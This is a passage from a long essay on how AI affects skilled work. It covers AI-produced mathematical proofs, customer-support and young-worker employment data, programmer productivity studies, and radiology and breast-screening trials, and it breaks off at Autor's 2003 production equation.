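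The second account seems more likely for judgement in pursuit of a fixed goal. A 199-page proof requires many decisions about what to try and what to prove first, and completing it shows that enough of them were good. These decisions are hypotheses in Autor's sense, and machines now form them. In some cases people helped, which makes it harder to tell how much of the judgement was the machine's. Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that they shared the early work more evenly.

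The evidence on whether AI can choose research goals is weak either way. Brown's remark is several months old, and the experiments in AI research tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of what people call judgement is wanting to know something. Mathematicians will still want to understand prime numbers whatever machines can do, though that does not guarantee anyone a job.

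### What mathematicians do now

Some mathematicians are working to understand results that machines have found. Radziwiłł, Dunn and other number theorists spent the weeks after October 6 studying the quasi-Riemann proof and its consequences. Tim Santens, who had considered the result "complete science fiction", told Proofs and Prompts that mathematics would have to change massively as a research discipline.

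*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a lecture by Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians. Tao argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on what he called digestion. By this he meant refereeing, explaining and publishing proofs, and finding for each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". A right proof makes clear why the theorem holds and gives other people methods they can reuse.

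The proof of the Riemann hypothesis badly needs an explanation that people can understand. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent advocate of Lean, said after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

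De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument is not a proof if it gives people no understanding. Their definition matches much of what mathematicians value, but it does not make the theorem any less certain. People can now rely on the Riemann hypothesis being true, though they have so far gained very little from the argument that they can use on other problems.

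Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives a practical reason to keep people involved in mathematical research. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could use them to do all sorts of new things, some with practical value. He makes an exception for anyone "happy to outsource the task of understanding" to AI as well.

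AI can sometimes explain its proofs well enough for specialists to follow. The quasi-Riemann paper was 199 pages long, and specialists were beginning to see how it worked within two weeks. If most AI proofs were explained this clearly, mathematicians would have much less work to do to understand them. But reading such papers would still take years of training. Students have traditionally got much of that training by proving modest new results of their own, and these are now among the easiest results to get from AI.

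## The value of experience in customer support and programming

A support agent who has spent ten years at a software company may know that a certain error message usually means the customer's accountant has changed a setting, although the manual lists it as a network fault. A senior programmer may know to leave an odd-looking line in the billing system alone because one large client depends on it. Nobody has written either fact down. On one view, such knowledge of exceptions, clients and systems makes experienced office workers safer from automation than beginners, whose knowledge comes mostly from the kinds of textbooks and manuals that AI models have also been trained on.

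The rival view is that experienced workers leave records of their methods. Call centres store the conversations in which agents solve problems, and software companies keep every version of their code. A model can learn from thousands of these records and pass the experts' methods on to new workers in their first week.

If the first view is right, companies should keep their veterans and hire fewer beginners. If the second is right, beginners with AI should catch up with the veterans, whose experience would then be worth less.

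### A tool that copied the best agents

Early evidence favoured the second view. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The assistant read the customer's messages and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations to favour the kinds of reply that successful agents gave.

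Customer support agents with the AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues an hour, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The increase was 14 percent in the study's first version, which Fortune (2026) cites. The gains went mainly to beginners. In the first version, the newest and least skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

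The assistant therefore seems to have replaced about four months of practice. That is a large share of what a support agent needs to learn, but it is weak evidence about jobs where people are still learning after ten years. The assistant learned from conversations like those of veteran agents, so the veterans helped to train a tool that competes with them.

These results come from an early language model that could only make suggestions. A current chatbot can handle a whole conversation, and a company that can automate calls has less reason to care how quickly beginners learn to answer them.

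### Call-centre jobs since ChatGPT

If the number of issues stayed the same and every agent resolved 15 percent more of them an hour, call centres would need 13 percent fewer hours of work. Employment has fallen by less than that. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, put worldwide headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the workforce-data company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the most recent eight.

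The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office work, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump would probably have affected both.

Experience in a call centre does not seem to help much elsewhere. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of call-centre workers in middle-income countries who switched to other kinds of work moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Knowing one company's customers and products may protect an agent from dismissal, but it is less useful to the next employer.

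In the Philippines, however, call centres are still growing. The industry association says that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7 percent, and now employ 1.68 million. The Straits Times points out that we cannot tell from the total how many people the industry would have hired without AI. The association has also cut its best-case 2028 target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, though the original target may simply have been too ambitious.

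Both sets of figures could be right if companies in rich countries are moving their remaining calls abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries by helping people work across languages. In that case, AI could reduce customer support jobs in the United States and increase them in the Philippines.

Companies would save a lot by automating more calls. *Where will call center workers go*, a LessWrong forum post, put the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and a few cents with AI. It also noted that some companies had dismissed their call-centre staff and soon rehired them, and that customers strongly preferred dealing with people. Given the large difference in cost, the modest fall in employment suggests that many calls are still hard to automate or that companies are slow to try.

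Chatbots are likely to take over the easy support calls first, such as password resets. That leaves people with disputed bills and faults that nobody has seen before. Experienced agents are better at these, and beginners lose the simple calls they used to practise on.

### Young workers in American payrolls

Payroll records show whether employers are treating beginners and veterans differently across many occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. The most exposed group includes software developers, customer service representatives and accountants.

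Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19 percent fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

The next table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed groups at firms that had been in the data since 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

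| Age | Difference in growth, percentage points | After allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the differences for the youngest workers are statistically significant, and the one that adjusts for education is only weakly significant. Employers are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not dismissing more of them, and base pay has changed little.

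Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked for signs that tacit knowledge protects people. They rated occupations by how much each depends on formal education and how much it depends on work experience and on-the-job training. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on experience. This fits the first view, although the result for formal knowledge is no longer significant after allowing for education.

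Other researchers have found the same difference by age. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) used American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. Junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the other firms, mainly because the adopters hired more slowly. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that employment in occupations more exposed to AI had fallen only for younger workers, and that the effect on total unemployment was slight at most.

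### Interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that young people's employment fell too soon for AI to be the main cause. Much of the fall had happened by June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. The two economists, who work at Google, blame higher interest rates instead. The US central bank raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and the economists say the downturn began months before ChatGPT's release (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026).

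In reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) accepted that interest rates affect employment in general but doubted that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Allowing for this sensitivity barely changed the difference for the youngest workers, from 17.9 points to 17.8. But the paper's measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

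Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped, which could have hurt young programmers even without AI. But in the firms tracked since 2021, leaving out all computer occupations only reduces the difference for the youngest workers from 19.3 points to 19.0, and leaving out technology firms reduces it to 16.6. The pandemic boom favoured exposed occupations in general. Their lead over the least exposed ones grew by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The end of the boom can explain the first 13 points of that fall, but the other 17 took exposed occupations well below their position before the pandemic.

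A weak job market hurts beginners most, even without automation. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market in which people with jobs keep them and newcomers can't get in. Inertia may therefore protect experienced workers more than their knowledge does, since companies find it easier not to hire a beginner than to dismiss a veteran. However, firms in the payroll data still hire enough experienced workers to replace those who leave exposed jobs, but no longer hire enough young workers to replace the young ones who leave.

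The effect also looks much smaller in some other data. From 2022 to 2024, a national survey showed a difference of only 2.2 percentage points among the youngest workers, compared with 13.2 in the payroll records, though the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernaes and Kostøl, 2026) found almost no difference in Norway, where employment grew by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026.

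In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among American graduates in the summer of 2026. Graduates who could not get jobs exposed to AI may have taken other jobs, in which case they would not count as unemployed.

AI is probably one cause of the weak hiring of young office workers in the United States, but not the only one. Iscenko and Curto Millet's objection is stronger for the first year of the decline than for the next three, when the gap kept widening even after interest rates had stopped rising. The size of AI's effect is much less certain, because allowing for education halves the estimate. That adjustment may remove the effect of a separate cause, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or part of AI's own effect, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge universities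 teach.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, tested whether AI made expert programmers faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) summarises the trial. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in their own software projects. The projects typically had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had known them for five years on average. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer on those tasks, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, but believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

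The developers knew their projects' exceptions, which is the kind of knowledge that is valuable according to the first view. The AI tools of early 2025 lacked this information, so explaining a task to them and checking the result could take longer than writing the code.

METR tried to repeat the experiment in 2026, but the results became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. Their refusal suggests that the tools had become more useful, though developers had badly misjudged how much the tools helped them before. It also biases any new measurement, because the developers who gain most from AI are the least willing to take part.

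Larger studies from the same period found that individual programmers felt faster, but their organisations did not speed up. In a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals, which Liang cites, 75 percent felt more productive with AI. But each 25 percent rise in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent less software delivered and 7.2 percent less stability. Faros AI, which collects data on software teams, found that more than 10,000 developers were writing more code, but their companies were not delivering products measurably faster. People still had to review the additional code and make it work with the rest of the software.

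Agents have since become much more capable, as the rising success rate of OpenAI's research agents shows. An agent asked to change a billing system can find the relevant files, write the code, run the tests and fix whatever fails.

A senior engineer still has to decide whether existing customers will keep their old price, whether the company can tolerate an hour's interruption, and whether the tests cover a client with an unusual contract. These decisions require knowledge of the business and the authority to take risks on its behalf, but not much programming. An agent with access to old emails and contracts could supply some of the knowledge, but the company would have to give it the authority.

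### How much work do new decisions create?

Liang offers a simple model of how much human work remains. In it, a project is a series of decisions, some of them new, meaning the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. People specify what they want for each new decision, check the results and correct mistakes. The model also includes time spent dividing the work into pieces. If the share of new decisions stays the same, a project twice as large requires twice as much human effort, however capable the agent is, because a better agent only reduces the effort per decision.

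The table shows a project of 1,000 decisions, using values that Liang chose for a simulation. Specifying a new decision takes one unit of effort, and correcting a mistake takes two. The weaker agent gets 95 percent of routine decisions right and 30 percent of new ones. The better agent gets 99 percent and 70 percent right, and catches 80 percent of its own mistakes.

| Agent | New decisions | Specifying | Checking | Correcting | Total effort |
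|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 100 | 100 | 50 | 230 | 380 |
| Weaker | 300 | 300 | 50 | 490 | 840 |
| Weaker | 800 | 800 | 50 | 1,140 | 1,990 |
| Better | 300 | 300 | 20 | 39 | 359 |

If a project would take 1,000 units of effort without AI, the weaker agent reduces that effort when few decisions are new and adds to it when most are. Liang explains METR's result this way. With the better agent, people spend hardly any time on corrections, and more than 80 percent of their work is saying what they want. Experienced staff should be best at that, because they know which questions will matter later.

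Liang acknowledges that the conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model treats decisions as separate, but a single instruction, such as "follow the rules we use for European customers", can settle hundreds of them. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing during the project. If the agent instead remembered each answer, the chance that a decision is new might fall from certainty for the first to one in two for the second, one in three for the third and so on. A person would then have to specify only about 7 of the first 1,000 decisions and 10 of the first 10,000. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the model to fail, and says that current agents manage it only by keeping notes and earlier messages in view.

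The amount of checking doesn't have to grow with the project either. A random sample of 400 decisions is enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the project contains 10,000 decisions or a million. Sampling works well for product descriptions, where a few mistakes do little harm, but poorly for a payment system, where the sample could easily miss a single bad decision that loses all the customers' money.

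People sometimes discover what they want only after they start, and each discovery adds a new decision. Assuming that they know beforehand is therefore another way to underestimate human work. For example, a client who asks for a simple booking page may realise only on seeing it that regular customers should be able to book first.

The model is therefore more useful for identifying what determines human effort than for predicting that this effort will always grow with the project. It also doesn't predict how many experienced people would have jobs. In an extension of the model, the best team size for a large project falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that multiply each person's output by ten, because each person has to coordinate with more output from everyone else. Liang chose the values behind these numbers for illustration, but the result shows that experience could remain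 essential even if many experienced people lost their places on the team.

### Do longer tasks defeat AI?

Liang also argues that people must keep checking because small errors add up, as they do for a cleaning robot. If every step of a task can fail independently, an AI that completes 60 percent of one-hour tasks should complete only 0.6 percent of ten-hour tasks.

Workers' ratings of AI output show nothing like this. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave 41 language models more than 12,000 examples of tasks from across the US economy. They chose text-based tasks that AI could plausibly speed up. People with experience of the work then gave more than 60,000 ratings, judging how a manager would receive each answer. A score of 7 out of 9 meant the answer was just good enough to use without changes, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that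 it was better.

The models' answers were usable in 60 percent of cases, at least as good as an average worker's in 49.7 percent, and superior in 27 percent. When a task took people ten times as long, the share of usable answers fell by only about 6.6 percentage points. Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks, so Mertens and colleagues compare progress to a rising tide rather than to waves that suddenly sweep away one kind of work after another. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, it would reach 88 to 97 percent on most of these tasks by 2030.

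This suggests that long tasks won't stay human simply because they are long. But the ratings are a weak test of experience, because the models received each task as a written example and the raters judged how good the answer looked without putting it to use. A polished reply to an imaginary customer could earn a 9, even though the same reply to a real customer might promise a refund that the contract rules out. An experienced agent would have known to check the contract. The ratings measure how well AI does once somebody has written down what matters, which is often the experienced worker's contribution.

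### Where would new experts come from?

If experience protects office workers, people need a way to acquire it. Traditionally, beginners have done simple work that offset part of the cost of training them. Suppose a junior programmer costs a firm $90,000 in the first year, including a senior colleague's time, and does simple work worth $70,000. The firm is investing $20,000, which it hopes to recover as the programmer improves. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, that work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, and the investment rises to $85,000.

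Few firms will train a programmer if a competitor can hire that person away as soon as the training is over. It can make sense for each firm to hire only experienced people, but if they all do, they will run out of experienced people to hire. The shortage would take years to appear. Someone who would have started work in 2024 might have become a senior engineer around 2034, so today's payroll figures for experienced workers can't show whether a shortage is coming.

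One reply is that AI also makes training faster. The best evidence is the support agents who reached a six-month standard in two months. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found that agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it temporarily stopped working, so they had learned from it rather than just copying its suggestions. It is less clear whether this works for harder skills. A programmer who has only ever accepted an AI agent's fixes may not know where to start when the AI can't find the bug.

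Economists would also expect a shortage of senior staff to correct itself, because their pay would rise and firms would find it worth training more of them. This would happen eventually, but too late for a firm that needs a senior engineer next month, since a trainee might take ten years to be ready.

AI may learn to do senior work before a shortage of experienced workers arrives. In that case, companies would have been right to stop training people, and veterans would have been safe only for a while. Counting on this is risky for a company, partly because AI tools that learn from experts need new examples. When a product changes, old support conversations no longer contain the right answers, and somebody has to solve each new problem. That doesn't require many experts, though, because a tool can pass one person's solution on to thousands of colleagues.

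Employers could instead pay for training directly. The Straits Times recommends paid apprenticeships in which recruits move on to harder work under supervision. Call centres and software companies also have years of stored cases with known outcomes that beginners could practise on without risking a real customer's money. This would cost more than letting them learn on simple jobs that needed doing anyway, but hospitals already accept a similar cost when they train specialist doctors.

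## Reading medical scans

Hospitals spend years training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. Much of what they learn is tacit, so an experienced radiologist may tell a small tumour from an old scar at a glance but struggle to explain how. In 2003 economists expected computers to help doctors with diagnosis, but in 2016 a leading AI researcher said that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

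### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped create deep learning, compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but "hasn't yet looked down". *Is the singularity near?* quotes his next sentence as "People should stop training radiologists now." Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, because it could get much more experience. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* slightly paraphrases his remarks and includes his caveat that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

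The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that the other AI researchers on stage did not object. He separates Hinton's prediction about how well software would read images from Hinton's advice, which made sense only if reading images was most of the job and hospitals would let software do it.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. The later of his two original deadlines passed in November 2026.

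### Jobs, training places and pay

The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* lists 28,700 radiologist jobs in 2025 and projects 3 percent growth by 2035, the same as for all occupations.

Hospitals have also added training places. The table combines the first-year and second-year places that AuntMinnie (2026) reports from the national system for matching doctors to hospitals. Interventional radiologists use images to guide needles and fine tubes through the body.

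| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic radiology: places offered | 1,129 | 1,239 |
| Diagnostic radiology: places filled | 1,128 | 1,214 |
| Interventional radiology: places offered | 168 | 238 |
| Interventional radiology: places filled | 168 | 228 |

A few more places now go unfilled, but there is little sign that AI has deterred young doctors. High pay may be one reason. The median radiologist earned $420,860 in May 2025, more than eight times the median for all US workers. A survey by the doctors' network Doximity put average pay at $609,684. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports that radiologists' pay rose 6.6 percent that year, compared with 2 percent for doctors overall.

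Many employers still cannot find enough radiologists. In AuntMinnie's *ACR/RBMA workforce survey*, 67 percent of American radiologists said their practices were understaffed. Britain has 32 percent fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of more than 2,300 full-time posts, according to *UK radiology workforce gap widens*. That figure compares staffing with estimated need, not with advertised vacancies. The Royal College of Radiologists found that 36 percent of departments had hiring freezes in 2025, so some hospitals were short of money as well as candidates.

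### How much of the job is reading?

Suppose a doctor asks for a scan of a patient with stomach pain. A radiologist may first have to decide whether a different kind of scan would be safer or more useful. The radiologist then compares the images with last year's, decides whether a harmless-looking spot needs another test, and may call the surgeon. If the patient is bleeding internally, an interventional radiologist may thread a tube through an artery and block the leak.

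*The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa et al., 2013), an observational study in Vancouver hospitals, found that radiologists spent about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The figure is old, and the share varies with the job, since a radiologist who reads scans from home for several hospitals may do little else.

Still, it gives a rough idea of how much time automation could save. If AI halved the reading time and nothing else changed, 100 hours of radiologists' work would shrink to 82. If AI did all the reading, 64 hours would remain. Hinton's forecast about images could therefore have come true in full and still left most of a hospital radiologist's work to be done.

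### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Screening looks like the easiest part of radiology to automate. Radiologists in a screening programme read hundreds of similar images a week, most of them from healthy women, and later diagnoses show which cancers they missed. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps doctors spot abnormalities is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy (examination of the bowel with a camera).

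The largest breast-screening experiment is MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. With AI, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

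The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
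| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers in the group with AI and did 44 percent fewer readings. They called back 83 more women in that group and found 76 more cancers, so false alarms hardly increased.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include cancers that radiologists missed and cancers that grew later. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers showed, as they had aimed to, that the rate with AI was no more than 20 percent higher, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

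The rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The next screening would probably have caught some of the other 65. Others might never have harmed the woman, a particular worry with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of these with AI and 45 without. If AI mostly brings diagnosis forward, the women screened without it should have more cancers at their next screening.

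MASAI compared two ways of using radiologists, and the software never read a mammogram alone. Most of the reduction in radiologists' work came from dropping the second reader. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so the same arrangement would save them almost no work.

### AI alone, doctors alone and the two together

The best recent evidence on AI working alone comes from Google's breast-screening software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares the software with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 old mammograms from the British health service. The software caught 54.1 percent of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 39 months of the scan, and the radiologists caught 43.7 percent. Both figures are low partly because some of those cancers had barely begun when the scan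 was taken. The software wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of healthy women, and the radiologists 4.8 percent.

That makes the software at least as good as a single specialist at this one task. But when the researchers ran it on current patients' mammograms at 12 sites, without letting it affect their care, they had to reset the score at which it flagged a mammogram because the new images differed from the old ones. A hospital that relied on such software would need somebody to notice such changes.

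Newer software may not improve much on these results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version that MASAI used with a later one. The later version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but both versions gave it to about 45 percent of interval cancers. Several competing systems have nearly the same overall accuracy, which may mean that AI alone is approaching a limit. Some interval cancers leave no trace on the earlier mammogram, so the limit may come from the images rather than the software.

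A doctor with AI does not always do better than AI alone, even though the doctor can accept its good advice and reject the bad. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions for some cases and not others. The predictions did not consistently improve diagnoses, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen. The researchers concluded that a hospital would usually do better to give a case either to a radiologist or to AI than to both.

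Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and trust AI too much. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to see when the machine is wrong. Trainees would therefore have to keep practising readings that AI could do for them. MASAI shows that radiologists and AI can work together in screening, where the software was mainly used to choose which images a second radiologist would read, but it does not show that the remaining radiologist improved on the software's own result.

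### Unusual cases

Software learns to recognize a condition best when it has thousands of examples. A rare bone disease may have only a few, and a patient with an unusual implant and two diseases may resemble nobody in the training data. In such cases, a radiologist can consult the patient's history, look up similar cases or ask a colleague.

*Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly, while GPT-5, the best model, got 30 percent right. GPT-5 has had several successors, so the gap has probably narrowed. The test also left out the easy scans that make up most of a radiologist's day.

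Better models can improve accuracy on unusual cases. Errors on these cases justify having a person read every scan only if the software can't identify which cases are unusual. Otherwise, it could pass those to radiologists and read the rest, as Amazon's picking station does with awkward items. But if it mistook an unusual scan for a routine one, a patient could be sent home with an undiagnosed tumour.

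### Legal responsibility and payment

If a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient can sue, and a regulator can take away the radiologist's licence. If software reading the scan alone missed it, a court would have to decide whether the developer, the hospital or nobody was at fault. Many hospitals would rather have a doctor sign the report than face that uncertainty.

A radiologist who approves 300 AI reports an hour is accepting the blame for them without really checking them, so the signature doesn't make the diagnoses more accurate. Lawmakers could make developers liable instead, and developers confident in their software could insure against its mistakes. Injured patients will still need compensation, but it doesn't have to come from the person who looked at the scan.

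Rules also require doctors to read some scans. American regulations require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that the German screening programme requires two radiologists to read each one independently. Payment reinforces these rules, because American insurers usually pay one fee for taking a scan and another for a doctor's interpretation. A clinic that let software read the scan could lose the second fee.

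Governments choose the rules on legal responsibility and payment, perhaps for good reasons, and can change them. American insurers already pay for software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them.

### More scans

When a service gets cheaper, people usually buy more of it, which can protect jobs even if each unit takes less work. Based on the Vancouver figure, halving the reading time would cut radiologists' total work by 18 percent. If the rest of their work grew in proportion to the number of scans, hospitals would have to do 22 percent more scans to use up the time saved, or 56 percent more if AI did all the reading.

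A lower price alone might not increase demand much. Suppose a scan costs $500, of which $100 pays for the reading. Halving the cost of the reading would take only 10 percent off the price, and insured patients might not notice. Shorter waits may matter more. In a country like Britain, which has too few radiologists, faster reading would let hospitals do scans that patients already need.

The American College of Radiology says that imaging has grown faster than the number of radiologists, partly because of an ageing population, new technology and unnecessary scans. It projects that the number of scans Americans have will rise by 17 to 25 percent by 2055, depending on the type, with MRI growing least and CT most. That growth would roughly offset the time saved if automation halved the work of reading scans, but not if it eliminated that work.

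How demand responds to price depends on patients and doctors rather than on AI's ability. Governments and insurers influence it when they decide whom to screen and what to pay for. If demand rises, the extra scans mean more reading for radiologists only while a person has to read them, but they mean more work for imaging technicians either way, because somebody has to position the patient and run the scanner. The San Francisco Bay Area is already 600 technicians short, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

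### Withdrawing human review in stages

A government that trusts AI more can still phase out doctors gradually. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample.

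Utah had already used this method to renew prescriptions with AI from another company, Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after five months doctors were still reviewing every case. They agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, the share approved by at least one doctor rose to 97 percent. Two doctors can disagree about a renewal, so not every disagreement was the AI's mistake.

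The acne pilot is so small that even if doctors found no harmful mistake among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. That rate may be acceptable for skin creams, but breast screening would need far longer stages, because 500 women would have about three detectable cancers between them, too few to tell good software from bad. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to justify removing one of two readers from most mammograms.

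Screening programs could next let software clear the lowest-risk mammograms alone while radiologists check a random sample. The number of readings by radiologists would then no longer have to grow with the number of women screened.

### Was Hinton wrong or early?

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. American hospitals take on roughly 1,100 trainees in diagnostic radiology a year, and training takes about five years. If they had stopped in 2016, the country would now have more than 5,000 fewer radiologists, and most people in the profession already say their practices are understaffed.

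His defenders can reply that vacancies and high pay are weak evidence of what software can do. If the law requires a doctor to read every scan, hospitals will compete for doctors even if software could read the scans. The forum post that recorded the ten-year deadline allowed for this. Its question was whether AI could replace radiologists, leaving aside any rules that require a trained doctor.

This defence is fairly strong for breast screening. Software now matches or beats a single radiologist at finding cancers in mammograms, and many programmes still have two people read each one mainly because a rule requires it. A trial in which software alone read some mammograms could show whether the remaining reader is also there mostly because of a rule.

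This defence of Hinton's prediction is much weaker for the rest of radiology. Software cannot thread a tube into a bleeding artery, whatever the rules allow, and the evidence still favoured specialists on difficult scans when researchers last compared the two. Hinton was probably early about screening and wrong about the profession, because he treated the part of the job best suited to deep learning as the whole job.

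## Whether the remaining work would be plentiful and well paid

Machines have not taken over the work of radiologists or house cleaners. The median American radiologist earns more than eight times as much as the median worker, while cleaners earn less than most people. Work that is hard to automate is therefore not always well paid, and it may not be plentiful either.

Economists have been more confident about the number of jobs than about pay. Autor describes a 2014 poll of leading American academic economists, in which 88 percent agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. But 43 percent agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason median wages had stagnated over the previous decade, while 28 percent disagreed.

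### The 2003 model

Autor and colleagues wrote their theory of routine and non-routine work as an equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b
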